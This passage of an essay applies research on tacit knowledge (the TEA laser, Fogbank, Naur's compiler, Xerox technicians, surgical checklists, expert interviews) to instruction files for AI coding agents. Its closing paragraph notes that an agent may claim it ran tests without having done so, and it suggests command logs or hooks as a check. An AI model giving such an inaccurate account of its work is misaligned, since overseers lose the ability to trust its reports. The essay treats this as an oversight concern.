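Writing something down can also lose the writer money or standing. Bartholomaei describes a study by Hayes and Walsham (2000) of sales representatives whose employer made them enter their leads in a shared database. The representatives feared for their income and status, so they entered many leads only well after the deal had closed. Companies similarly worry about their rivals, who can copy knowledge more easily once it is explicit.

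*Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken's short version of their 2000 academic article, uses the term "organizational silence" for workplaces where people know about a problem but don't tell their superiors. Employees there believe that speaking up is dangerous or useless. Morrison and Milliken trace this to managers who fear criticism from below and who assume that employees are self-interested, that top management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. Employees then draw conclusions from little evidence. If someone speaks up and later misses a promotion, the story may spread that speaking up was the reason. Employees may exaggerate the risk, but they still keep quiet.

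Morrison and Milliken cite a survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly. In their own interviews with working MBA students, 85% had at some time felt unable to raise a concern at work. The Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Silence and Upward Communication*, which summarises a 2003 study by Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, gives the same percentage for 40 full-time employees, who may well be the same people. These figures show that silence is common, but they come from questions about raising concerns and opinions, not about writing down how work gets done. They also do not test the theory of what causes silence.

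The accountant's unofficial veto over changes to invoice data is closer to what Morrison and Milliken describe, since writing it down would show the head of engineering that the official arrangement is not followed in practice. They recommend that organisations reward people who bring forward sensitive information and let them do so anonymously. Anonymity is difficult with an instruction file, because the version history normally records who added each line, and colleagues and managers can also read the file.

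### What one line is worth

A formula can bring most of these costs together. It is only an illustration, taken from none of the economists above, and its numbers are invented. The value V of one line in an instruction file is

V = N(p·q·[a·L − (1 − a)·S] − k) − c

- N is the number of tasks the agent does while the line is in the file.
- p is the chance that a task needs the line.
- q is the chance that the agent applies the line when a task needs it.
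- a is the share of the time that the line is true.
- L is the loss that the line prevents when it is true.
- S is the loss when the agent follows the line after it has become stale, meaning that it was once true and no longer is.
- k is the cost of reading the line, which every task incurs because the harness loads the whole file.
- c is the cost of writing the line and keeping it up.

Suppose the agent does 1,000 tasks and applies the line in 90% of those that need it, and the line is true 95% of the time. Applying the line saves $50 when it is true and loses $80 when it is stale. Reading it costs 2 cents per task, and writing and maintaining it costs $80 in total. The expected benefit for each task that needs the line is 0.9 × (0.95 × $50 − 0.05 × $80), or $39.15. If one task in 50 needs it (p = 0.02), the expected benefit over 1,000 tasks is $783, which leaves $683 after subtracting $20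 for reading and $80 for writing and maintenance. If only one task in 5,000 needs it (p = 0.0002), the expected benefit is $7.83, and writing the line loses about $92.

| Line | V with c = $80 | V with c = $0 |
|---|---|---|
| Common (p = 0.02) | $683 | $763 |
| Rare (p = 0.0002) | −$92 | −$12 |
| Rare but serious (p = 0.0002, L = $5,000) | $754 | $834 |
| Common but often stale (p = 0.02, a = 0.5) | −$370 | −$290 |

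The formula assumes that the loss always occurs when an agent lacks the line. If the agent would often find the fact by searching the code, L should be smaller.

### Why rare exceptions stay unwritten

At these prices the rare line never pays for itself, however many tasks the agent does, because reading it costs more than it saves. A hundred such lines, each for a different exception, would together apply to about as many tasks as the single common line. But writing them all would cost $8,000, and reading them over 1,000 tasks would cost another $2,000, for a benefit of $783. A team can therefore be right to leave them all out, even if the agent then goes wrong in one task out of 50 because it lacks one of them.

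The calculation changes when a mistake is expensive. With the other numbers unchanged, a line that one task in 5,000 needs is worth writing if it prevents a loss of more than about $590. Making 40,000 invoices unreadable would surely cost the shop more than that, so on these figures the warning about the old status code was worth writing, and there must be another reason it was left out.

Perhaps nobody at the shop could estimate p or L before something went wrong. Anthropic's advice to add a line when an agent makes the same mistake a second time is an easy way to test whether p is high. The advice fails for rare and serious mistakes, because the first one does the damage and the second may be years away.

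An engineer may also leave a line unwritten because the company gets most of the benefit. The common line brings the company $763 before the cost of writing it. If the engineer spends $80 worth of time on it and receives only 5% of that benefit, about $38, the engineer loses about $42, even though the line is worth $683 to the company after that cost. Any risk to the engineer's standing adds to the loss.

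### What cheaper writing changes

Steinmueller (2022), in *Economics of knowledge codification*, points out that the technologies of codification are open to innovation. Language models are a large innovation of this kind because they can turn a correction or a chat thread into a tidy instruction in seconds, which lowers c in the formula. When c is $80, a line pays for itself only if at least one task in about 390 needs it, but when c is zero, one in about 1,960 is enough. Even then, the line that one task in 5,000 needs loses $12, because the agent must read it for every task.

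A team can reduce the reading cost by moving rare instructions into files that the agent opens only when a task needs them. If both writing and unnecessary reading were free, the rare line would be worth about $8 per 1,000 tasks. But the agent would have to recognise when it needed the file, which could lower q.

Making lines cheaper to write does not raise a, the share of the time that a line is true. A well-drafted line about the release freeze goes out of date just as fast as a clumsy one. A model could also recheck old lines, but it would need evidence that something had changed, and the finance department's plans are not in the code. With the losses assumed here, a line that is true less than about 62% of the time does harm even if writing and reading it cost nothing. A more obedient agent increases that harm. If q rises from 0.9 to 1, the often-stale line in the table loses $400 instead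 of $370.

A lower c also doesn't make the agent more likely to apply a line. It could make the agent less likely to do so if teams respond by writing much longer files, since Anthropic warns that agents follow longer files less reliably. And a model can't draft a line about the accountant's veto until someone has recorded it.

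## Case studies of manuals and the work they describe

Several researchers have compared written instructions with the work they describe, by watching people do it, interviewing them, or reconstructing what happened after a failure. In these cases, the instructions left out things the work depended on. Some of the people who knew these things deliberately withheld them, others never thought to mention them, and a few did not know they mattered.

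### Building a laser from published papers

In January 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that ran at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had run one at much more than half that pressure. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced the design's spread to Britain. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, and interviewed people at each. He later interviewed people at the North American laboratories that the British ones had learned from. A working laser was a clear sign that the knowledge had been passed on.

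The builders had journal articles, advance copies of papers and internal reports. Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had telephoned, visited or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the device.

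Some scientists withheld information because they saw other laboratories as competitors. One member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough to let anyone else do it. Others welcomed visitors and answered their questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors who did not know what to ask left without the information. The most helpful British laboratory was a government one, so far ahead of the universities that it had little to lose by sharing.

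Other details went unmentioned, though nobody was keeping them secret. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins describes a circuit diagram that showed a large capacitor connected to the laser's top electrode but not how far apart the two should be. Someone working only from the diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the connecting wire too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a working laser would instead build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

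The experts were also wrong about what mattered. One laboratory's laser depended on an electrical property of its transformer that everyone thought insignificant. Another laboratory supplied written equations for the shape of its electrodes, which gave the false impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One group found this impossible, and Collins estimates that it could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by asking around. Another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape using templates, and an American laboratory had built one using lengths of aluminium banister rail as electrodes.

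Collins's examples support a narrower claim than his conclusion that people do not pass on skills in writing, because anyone who knew that the length of the wire, the transformer and the banister rail mattered could have described each in a sentence. Collins himself mentions a later article with scale drawings, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. An American laboratory that set out to follow the article first telephoned its authors to check the tolerances, and after the call decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. Collins did not yet know whether that laser would work.

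### What a case study can count

The laser study does not show how often written instructions fail. Collins does not say exactly how many laboratories tried to work from text alone. Even if five tried and all five failed, that would not prove that text rarely works, because a method that worked 45% of the time would still fail five times in a row about once in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Attempts that followed a visit often failed too, and Collins does not compare the two failure rates.

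He also says his example probably suited his argument unusually well. The field was new, so the scientists had not picked up its unwritten knowledge during their training, and much of that knowledge was built into equipment he could look at.

Selection bias also affects the other cases below. Auditors and historians study failures that cost millions, but few people write about a machine that someone assembled from the manual without trouble. A single well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of gap exists, and often how people filled it. To find out how common such gaps are, researchers would need to sample documents and tasks without knowing beforehand which had gone wrong.

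### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a material in the W76, a nuclear warhead carried by missiles on American submarines. Its composition is classified, but outside experts believe that it is an aerogel, an extremely light solid, according to TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee stopped making it in 1989. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains American warheads, began a programme to extend the W76's life, which required more Fogbank.

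According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the auditors who work for Congress, the agency had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s. When it started again, almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left, and the production plant was gone, leaving only a small pilot plant.

NNSA recognised the danger and planned to open a new plant by March 2005, which left two years to relearn the process. Meanwhile it would practise in the pilot plant and develop a substitute material. The new plant opened about a year late. The agency moved money from the pilot plant to other programmes and did less work there than planned. It also dropped the substitute, partly because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again. In all this, the agency did not apply a lesson it had already put in writing. GAO notes that NNSA's report on the lessons of an earlier warhead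 programme warned that having made something once was no guarantee of being able to repeat it.

In March 2007 NNSA found problems with the final batches. It launched an emergency effort called "Code Blue", which made Fogbank a priority for its laboratories and factories, but the first refurbished warhead was still a year late when it was ready in September 2008. GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million, made up of $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million for the substitute and $24 million to keep the assembly plant on standby.

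An article in a journal of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, which NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile* lists as *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (2009), later explained the technical problem. According to TWZ, which quotes the article, staff had reconstructed the process from historical records, and the new plant made a purer material than the old one had. This caused the problem, because the finished material needed an impurity that the original purification had left in. Fogbank's original makers had relied on the impurity without knowing it, so they had never specified an amount or checked that it was there. Once the new team understood this, it worked out the right amount and added the impurity in a separate step.

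In a list of questions and answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA said it "did not lose the recipe". It admitted only that the departure of experienced staff had made it harder to build a new plant. This contradicts GAO's statement that the agency had lost the knowledge of how to make the material. It is easier to reconcile with the Los Alamos article, because NNSA could have kept its full recipe and still failed to make the material, since the impurity had never been in the recipe.

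The delay had other causes besides the missing knowledge. GAO points out that the new plant opened about a year late and that the programme was delayed by about the same amount. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that poor planning and management mattered at least as much as the shortage of trained staff. The dispute was partly political. Supporters of a new warhead design used Fogbank to argue that the old designs could not be maintained indefinitely, while NukeWatch, which campaigns for disarmament, takes the successful restart as evidence that they could. Neither side disputes that the impurity played a part.

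### Withheld, unspoken and unrecognised knowledge

The laser builder who answered only the questions he was asked was withholding knowledge. A builder who always mounted the capacitor near the electrode never thought to mention it. The original makers of Fogbank did not recognise that they relied on the impurity, so they had no such knowledge to withhold or leave unsaid.

Each of these gaps needs a different remedy. The secretive builder might have talked if he had nothing to lose. Incentives would not have helped someone who had never noticed that the capacitor's position needed mentioning, but that detail would have come out if a newcomer had built a copy that failed and asked what was different. The retired Fogbank makers could not have supplied the missing fact in an interview because none of them knew it, so the new team had to discover it by investigating the material.

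In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) also distinguishes knowledge that people conceal from knowledge they do not recognise. Russian physicists had measured how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire, and Western groups did not manage to repeat the measurements until 1999, about 20 years later. Collins attributes at least part of the delay to a failure to pass on tacit knowledge.

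The weapons programme had a similar case to Fogbank in the making of pits, the plutonium cores of nuclear warheads. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made them until 1989, and Los Alamos later had to learn to make them again. A column in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* (2003) reports that a leaking gas pipe at Rocky Flats had improved the result by letting in oxygen. An engineer following good practice would have repaired the leak. Coggeshall (2020), in *Raiders of the Lost Archive*, describes hundreds of boxes of Rocky Flats data, laboratory notebooks and welding procedures in a vault in Denver. Los Alamos still brought people out of retirement to learn how they had done the work.

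Something similar could happen in the invented shop's billing software. Suppose a monthly report has always listed invoices in the order clerks entered them, only because the database happens to return them that way. A script in the finance department depends on that order, but nobody at the shop knows this, so nobody could have put a warning in an instruction file. An agent asked to make the report faster could change the order and break the script. If the agent ran the old and new versions on the same invoices and compared the results, it would at least see that something had changed.

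### When the designers leave

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi worried that weapons designers' tacit knowledge could be lost. They interviewed people who had designed nuclear weapons at the American laboratories. These designers had physics textbooks, records of past tests and elaborate computer simulations, but said they also needed judgement, for example about how far to trust a simulation when a new design departed from those already tested. New designers acquired this judgement over years by working beside experienced ones and seeing test explosions confirm or refute their predictions.

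The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if design work also stopped and a generation of designers retired, the remaining documents would not be enough to replace what they knew. Nuclear weapons would then be partly "uninvented". People could develop them again but would have to relearn a good deal that the first designers had known.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also looked at how countries had acquired the bomb. The Soviet Union obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb through spies, but did not explode its copy until 1949. Britain, which had sent scientists to Los Alamos during the war, did not test its first bomb until 1952. MacKenzie and Spinardi take these histories as a sign that each country had to reinvent part of the technology. The dates alone are weak evidence for this, because both countries also had to build the reactors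 and plants that produce plutonium, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. The interviews are better evidence, although designers who fear for their profession have a reason to stress how hard they would be to replace.

Fogbank partly tests MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument. The lost knowledge concerned manufacturing, not design, and NNSA recovered it within eight years. The new team could make a batch, examine it and try again. Designers may no longer explode a warhead, so they have no equally direct way to check their judgement. But the laboratories never stopped working on warheads, so the complete break that MacKenzie and Spinardi feared has not happened. TWZ describes plans to base another warhead, the W93, on designs that the United States had already tested.

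In *Programming as Theory Building*, the computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) argued that even a program's full text is not enough to convey the work behind it, though it looks like a much more complete record because anyone can read it. His main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. One group had written a good compiler for a programming language, and a second group wanted to adapt it to a slightly larger language and a different computer. The second group received the full program with notes, a long written discussion of the design, and a promise of advice from the first group.

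The second group sent its proposed changes to the authors for review. In several important cases it had overlooked features of the existing design that would have met its needs, and had proposed patches that would have spoiled the design. The authors saw this at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the compiler without the authors' help. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but so many haphazard additions had accumulated that it no longer served its purpose.

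Naur concluded that the real product of programming is a "theory" in the minds of the programmers. He took the term from Ryle and used it to mean the ability to explain how a program relates to the world it serves, justify each part, and see how a new requirement resembles something the program already does. Naur considered a program dead once the team that had its theory broke up, even if the program still ran. He thought newcomers could not recover the theory from documents alone and would usually do better to write a new program.

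Yet Naur says that the documentation discussed at length the features that the second group overlooked. The group had the information and did not see that it applied, so more writing might not have helped. Naur's second example is a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring factories. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it for years and could not think of any further document that would help them. Customers' programmers had the documentation but kept running into difficulties. The experienced programmers traced these difficulties to a poor understanding of the documentation and cleared them up easily.

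Naur does not name the organisations in either case, and he drew on his own experience or on what people involved had told him. The cases also don't justify his claim that recovering a theory from documents is "strictly impossible". The second group did get a working compiler, and nobody gave the same documents to other groups to see whether one would do better.

An agent working on an old codebase resembles the second group, except that it often has nobody to advise it. It can read the program and every note in the repository and still add a patch where the design already offers a better way. The patch may pass all the tests because, as Naur argued, many different changes can produce the same correct behaviour. A developer who knows the design can catch this in review, as the compiler's original developers did. If the developers stop reviewing changes closely, they may lose their own grasp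 of the design, leaving nobody able to notice such patches.

### Photocopiers, their users and their technicians

In the 1980s Xerox sold photocopiers that customers found difficult to operate. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at the company's research centre in Palo Alto, studied one with a built-in help system and published the results in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). Users told the machine what kind of copies they wanted, and a screen displayed instructions one step at a time. Suchman filmed first-time users working in pairs, because two people doing a job together talk about what they think is happening.

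The designers assumed that each job follows a plan. The machine tracked the user's place in the plan from a few signs, such as a button press or an opened cover. It could not detect the users' conversation, their puzzled looks or most of what they did with their hands. Suchman used columns in her transcripts to separate what the machine could detect from everything else. A person standing beside the users would often have quickly seen what had gone wrong.

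Some jobs required the user to repeat a step for each page, so the screen returned to an earlier instruction. Because the wording was the same in both cases, users could take this to mean either that they should continue with the next page or that they had made a mistake and should try again. At other times users went wrong without knowing it, because what they had done matched a step in a different job and the machine carried on. Users tried to work out what had happened by talking it over, with mixed success.

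Suchman compared a plan to the route a canoeist picks before going down rapids. Planning the route helps the canoeist get into a good position, but in the water they have to respond to the current. She saw plans as one resource people use when they act, and rejected the idea that plans control their actions. Her evidence shows how a correct instruction can still mislead when its author cannot see the reader's situation. But it came from a few sessions with beginners on one machine, so it cannot show how useful written steps are to people who already know a job.

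Julian Orr, another researcher at the same centre and a former technician, studied the Xerox technicians who repaired the machines. He went with them on service calls, ate with them and listened to them talk, and later described their work in *Talking about Machines* (1996). Their manuals were organised as decision trees. The technician performed a test, followed the branch for that result to the next test, and eventually arrived at a part to adjust or replace. A technician could in principle follow the tree without understanding the machine.

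The diagnostic trees covered the faults their writers had foreseen. They helped less when two faults interacted, when an error code was misleading, or when the problem came from how an office used its copier. They also gave instructions without reasons, so a technician who reached the end of a branch with the machine still broken had little to go on. To deal with this, the technicians told each other stories about difficult repairs. A story linked symptoms to a cause and the circumstances, and a colleague who later met similar symptoms could recall it.

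John Seely Brown, who headed the centre, and Paul Duguid retold one of Orr's cases in *Organizational Learning and Communities-of-Practice* (1991). A technician could not repair a machine whose error codes did not fit its behaviour, and the manual did not help. The specialist he called in was baffled too. Replacing the machine would have embarrassed them both and shaken the customer's confidence, so they spent hours running tests and exchanging stories about other machines until they had an explanation that fitted everything they had seen. They could then tell their colleagues the story of the repair.

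Brown and Duguid used the case to criticise how companies understand their own work. They distinguished canonical practice, the job as manuals and training describe it, from what employees do to get the job done. When technicians improvise successfully, the machines run and managers conclude that the manuals are adequate. They may then cut the training or the time together that technicians need to improvise. The argument is plausible, but it rests largely on Orr's observations in one company, and nobody counted how many repairs the decision trees handled without improvising.

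### Eureka, a database of repair tips

Some of what the technicians told each other turned out to be easy to write down. In the 1990s researchers at the Palo Alto centre worked with Xerox technicians, at first in France, on a database called Eureka. Daniel Bobrow and Jack Whalen, who took part, told its history in *Community Knowledge Sharing in Practice* (2002). A technician who solved a problem the manual did not cover could submit a tip giving the symptom, cause and remedy. Experienced colleagues checked each tip before it went out to everyone else, and the author's name stayed on it. Xerox extended the system to technicians in many other countries and estimated, without a controlled trial, that it saved about $100 million.

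Eureka also had advantages that many instruction files lack. Its readers had the same training as its writers, so a tip could leave most things out. Thousands of technicians serviced the same models, so an obscure fault in one city was likely to turn up in another, and even a tip about a rare fault could be worth writing. Technicians searched the collection for the symptom in front of them, so nobody had to read all of it before starting work. The name on each tip gave its author some credit for helping strangers, and review by colleagues kept out many mistakes.

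The database could hold only what somebody had already worked out. The two men with the misleading error codes didn't know what to write until the end of their long session. They could then have written a good tip that would have spared the next technician the same trouble.

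## Measured studies of checklists, expert accounts and the transfer of practices

Researchers have measured how much experts leave out of their accounts and how much written guidance improves results. They have done this mainly in hospitals, where staff already record deaths and complications, and less often in companies. The readers in all these studies were people, not AI agents.

### The surgical safety checklist

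The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist has 19 items, which an operating team confirms aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. Among other things, the team checks the patient's identity and the site of the operation, its members introduce themselves, and a nurse confirms that the sponge and needle count is complete. Surgical staff already know these steps and could easily state them, so studies of the checklist mainly measure whether a written reminder changes what people do.

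*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients operated on before eight hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 operated on afterwards. The hospitals ranged from large ones in Seattle and London to a rural district hospital in Tanzania. Major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0% of patients, and deaths from 1.5% to 0.8%.

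Thousands of hospitals then adopted the checklist. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used one. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared three-month periods before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, covering more than 215,000 procedures. The risks of death and of complications hardly changed, and chance could account for both differences.

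Neither study assigned the checklist at random. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues did so at two Norwegian hospitals in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*. They used a stepped-wedge design, in which groups start using the checklist one after another in random order, so researchers can compare groups that have it with groups still waiting. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *The Great Checklist Debate* (2015), complications fell by more than two fifths and patients went home 0.8 days sooner on average.

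| Study | Design | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | 8 hospitals, before and after | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues | 101 hospitals, before and after | 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) | 3.86% to 3.82% (not significant) |
| Haugen and colleagues | 2 hospitals, random order | 1.6% to 1.0% (not significant) | 19.9% to 11.5% |

### Why the checklist results conflict

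The Ontario study was large enough to detect a fall in deaths like the one in the eight hospitals. Its 95% confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, which excludes a halving. The mix of patients does not explain much of the difference between the studies either. About 61% of the Ontario procedures were day surgery, where deaths are rare, but even among patients who stayed in hospital the death rate fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%. The complication figures are harder to compare, because Urbach and colleagues took theirs from administrative records, which they accept are less reliable than patient charts.

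Something besides the checklist may have improved results in the eight hospitals. Each had a local project leader and the support of its management, and the researchers told each one where its practice was deficient before it introduced the checklist. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew they were in a study (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that the improvement did not depend on whether a data collector was in the operating room, but teams without one still knew about the study.

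The figures for individual hospitals do not point to a single cause. At one, the share of patients who received six basic safety measures barely changed, from 94.1% to 94.2%, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Formal team briefings were new to all eight hospitals and may have helped there, though nobody measured how consistently teams held them. At another hospital, the likely cause is easier to identify, because complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5% while the share of patients who got antibiotics correctly rose from 29.8% to 96.2%. Three hospitals had to change where they gave antibiotics to follow the checklist, so part of the benefit may have come from rearranging the work.

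The Ontario hospitals may not have used the checklist as fully as they reported. After June 2010 they reported compliance of 98% or more. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* describes an editorial in which Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, doubted such figures. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams completed the whole checklist in only 39% of operations after it became compulsory. The odds of death there fell by 77% for patients whose checklist was complete, but did not fall for the rest. This comparison exaggerates the checklist's effect, since staff are more likely to skip it in emergencies, when patients are also more likely to die.

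Training is another possible difference. Ontario did not require formal team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals introduced their checklist with some special programme. Most of the other studies with large effects combined the checklist with extensive training. But in an American study by Tillman and colleagues (2013), one of 25 reviewed in *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, staff received team training, monitoring and coaching, and deaths stayed at about 1%. Infections halved after bowel surgery but did not change significantly after other operations.

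The evidence since 2014 has not settled the matter. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a later review, covers 13 studies published up to 2021, none of which assigned the checklist at random. The Norwegian trial is the best evidence that the checklist can prevent complications, though it took place in only two hospitals and the surgical teams inevitably knew whether they were using the checklist. The Ontario result is the best evidence of what happens when an authority requires a checklist across a whole health system and relies on hospitals to report their own use. The halving of deaths reported in 2009 is probably much more than most hospitals can expect.

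### What experts leave out of their own accounts

Surgeons have also taken part in studies of how completely experts describe their own work. These studies use cognitive task analysis, a set of structured interview methods. Typically, an analyst asks an expert about the goal of a procedure, the equipment, each action and each decision, including when to choose one option over another. The analyst may play back a recording of the expert at work and ask about particular moments. The expert then corrects the written account, and the analyst merges it with other experts' accounts. At the invented online shop, an analyst could go through old clean-ups with the senior engineer who reviews billing changes and ask what would have changed each decision.

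Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three surgeons teaching colonoscopy (an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera) to trainees with little experience of it. The surgeons, who all had a reputation in their department as outstanding teachers, were told to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. The researchers later interviewed them, drew up a list of 26 essential steps and a separate list of decisions, and checked how many of these the surgeons had mentioned while teaching. The most thorough surgeon mentioned 61% of the steps, explained how to perform 50% and described 43% of the decisions. The other two explained how to perform 30% and 26% of the steps and described 25% and 38% of the decisions.

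Two later studies of emergency procedures found similar gaps. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) concerns cricothyrotomy, in which a surgeon cuts an opening in the front of the neck so the patient can breathe. Three experts who taught it left out an average of 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions, and explained how to carry out only 13% of the actions. Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert a temporary tube into a damaged leg artery. Those who described it without a structured interview omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decisions.

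Sullivan and colleagues explain the gaps by automation. With years of practice, experts come to perform a skill without conscious attention and lose access to the steps. That may be true of guiding the camera around a bend, but the list also includes obtaining the patient's consent and checking that the equipment works. Surgeons surely know they do these things and may have thought them too obvious to mention. The study cannot separate steps the surgeons could not recall from steps they did not think worth saying.

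### How much an interview recovers

Structured interviews recover much of what experts know, but not all of it. In the cricothyrotomy study, experts described 44% of the 46 items before the interviewer prompted them and 66% afterwards, so one expert's account would still lack about a third of the procedure. Combining accounts helps because different experts forget different things. If three experts each missed 34% of the items independently, all three would miss only about 4% (0.34³ ≈ 0.04). In practice, they probably tend to miss the same ones, especially if they trained together.

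Clark and colleagues report that cognitive task analysis produced an account about 70% more complete and accurate than unaided description. But only one of their ten surgeons had the structured interview, and that surgeon may have been better at explaining than the others.

Researchers calculate all these percentages against a list of what a complete account should contain, which they compile from interviews with experts. Anything that no expert mentions is missing from the list, so it is not counted as an omission. The studies therefore show that experts leave out much that they or their colleagues can put into words, which Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, but do not measure how much knowledge cannot be put into words.

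One decision on the colonoscopy list may be an example of this. The interviews established that the surgeon has to decide how far they can push without causing harm. A written guide can name the warning signs, but a trainee still has to learn what too much resistance feels like.

Interviews also take a lot of work. Sullivan and colleagues estimate that theirs took about 30 hours for one procedure, and they cite a rule of thumb of 30 to 35 hours for each hour of focused expertise. Few teams would spend that long on an instruction file unless the task is very common or very dangerous.

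### Whether fuller accounts make better learners

Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, tested whether a fuller account of a procedure improves performance. They randomly assigned 26 medical students and junior surgeons to a standard cricothyrotomy lesson or to one based on interviews with six experts. Both groups practised on a model. The group taught from the interviews averaged 17.75 out of 19 on performance, against 15.14 for the standard group, a difference of about one standard deviation. Their written test scores did not differ significantly.

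The result is less clear than one would expect from random assignment. The groups had different instructors, and the one who taught the fuller version was among the surgeons interviewed. The examiners' marking checklist came from the same interviews as the fuller lesson, so the group taught that lesson had studied the marking scheme. Its members also had a written aid beside them as they practised. Feldon and Stowe, in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, similarly object that earlier research changed both the source of the content and the design of the lesson. Clark, in *Cognitive task analysis for expert-based instruction in healthcare*, reports an average learning gain of 45% for teaching based on these methods, and the same caution applies to that figure.

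### Why good practices fail to spread within a company

Companies often find that one unit does a job much better than another, and that the better method does not spread. Szulanski (1996), in *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, studied 122 attempts to copy a practice from one unit to another in eight companies, including Chevron and Rank Xerox. The practices included software development procedures and methods of costing. He sent questionnaires about how much trouble the transfer had caused, and about nine possible barriers to it, to the unit that had the practice, the unit receiving it and a third party. He received 271 replies.

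Szulanski analysed the answers with canonical correlation, which weights each barrier and each measure of difficulty so that the two weighted sums correlate as strongly as possible. The correlation was 0.87, and barriers with larger weights contributed more to it.

| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| The receiving unit lacks the knowledge to absorb the practice | 0.53 |
| People do not know exactly why the practice works | 0.34 |
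| The two units have a distant or difficult relationship | 0.33 |
| The receiving unit lacks motivation | 0.18 |
| The wider organisation gives little support | 0.10 |
| The practice is unproven | 0.09 |
| The source unit does not seem reliable | 0.09 |
| The source unit lacks motivation | 0.05 |
| The receiving unit is poor at making new practices routine | −0.25 |

The negative weight surprised Szulanski, who suggests that units good at keeping to a routine first had to unlearn their old one. He mainly concluded that managers blame jealousy and lack of incentives when the larger obstacles are gaps in knowledge and poor contact between units. The laser builders and sales representatives, by contrast, did keep information to themselves, but the laser builders worked for rival laboratories and the representatives stood to lose income.

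The ranking is less certain than it looks. Because of missing answers, the main analysis used only 87 of the 271 questionnaires, though a second analysis of 142 ranked the same three barriers highest. The sample also includes few transfers that failed outright, because these were hard to find. The questions about barriers and difficulties overlap too. Whether the receiving unit knew what to ask counted as a difficulty, but it is close to whether the unit could absorb the practice, which counted as a barrier. Reluctance to share crucial knowledge also counted as a difficulty, so the low weight for the source's motivation may understate how much it mattered.

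Szulanski also did not measure the effect of written instructions separately. His scale for whether people know why a practice works includes questions on whether useful manuals exist and whether they describe precisely what people do. A practice that nobody understands could therefore score about the same as one that nobody has documented, although a better manual would help only with the second.

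In *Stickiness and the Adaptation of Organizational Practices*, Jensen and Szulanski found that adapting a practice to local conditions was associated with more difficulty in moving it between countries. They had expected adaptation to make the 122 transfers in their data easier. Changing a practice that nobody fully understands may break it, but units may also have made changes because the transfer was already going badly.

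### Which results apply to an agent as the reader

The findings on omission should apply to instruction files, because experts leave things out before anyone reads the text. An agent may also be less able than a surgical trainee to fill the gaps, because the trainee sees the surgeon perform the unmentioned steps and can ask about them, while the agent has only the text and whatever records its tools can reach.

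The percentages themselves probably do not transfer to AI agents. Most steps of a colonoscopy are in textbooks, and a model could supply many of them from its training. An agent's work suffers mainly when the writer omits something local, and none of these studies counted local steps separately. Software work also leaves more evidence than surgery does, since commands and code changes are often recorded.

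Some of the benefits of a checklist depend on human weaknesses. People get tired, lose their place and forget to fetch the list, whereas an agent's harness loads the whole instruction file before work starts. The agent can still overlook a line, and a single agent has no colleagues, so the benefit of briefing them disappears. The doubts about Ontario's self-reported compliance also apply to a team that accepts an agent's statement that it ran the tests. The team can do better by checking the command log or using a hook to run `make ledger-check` automatically.

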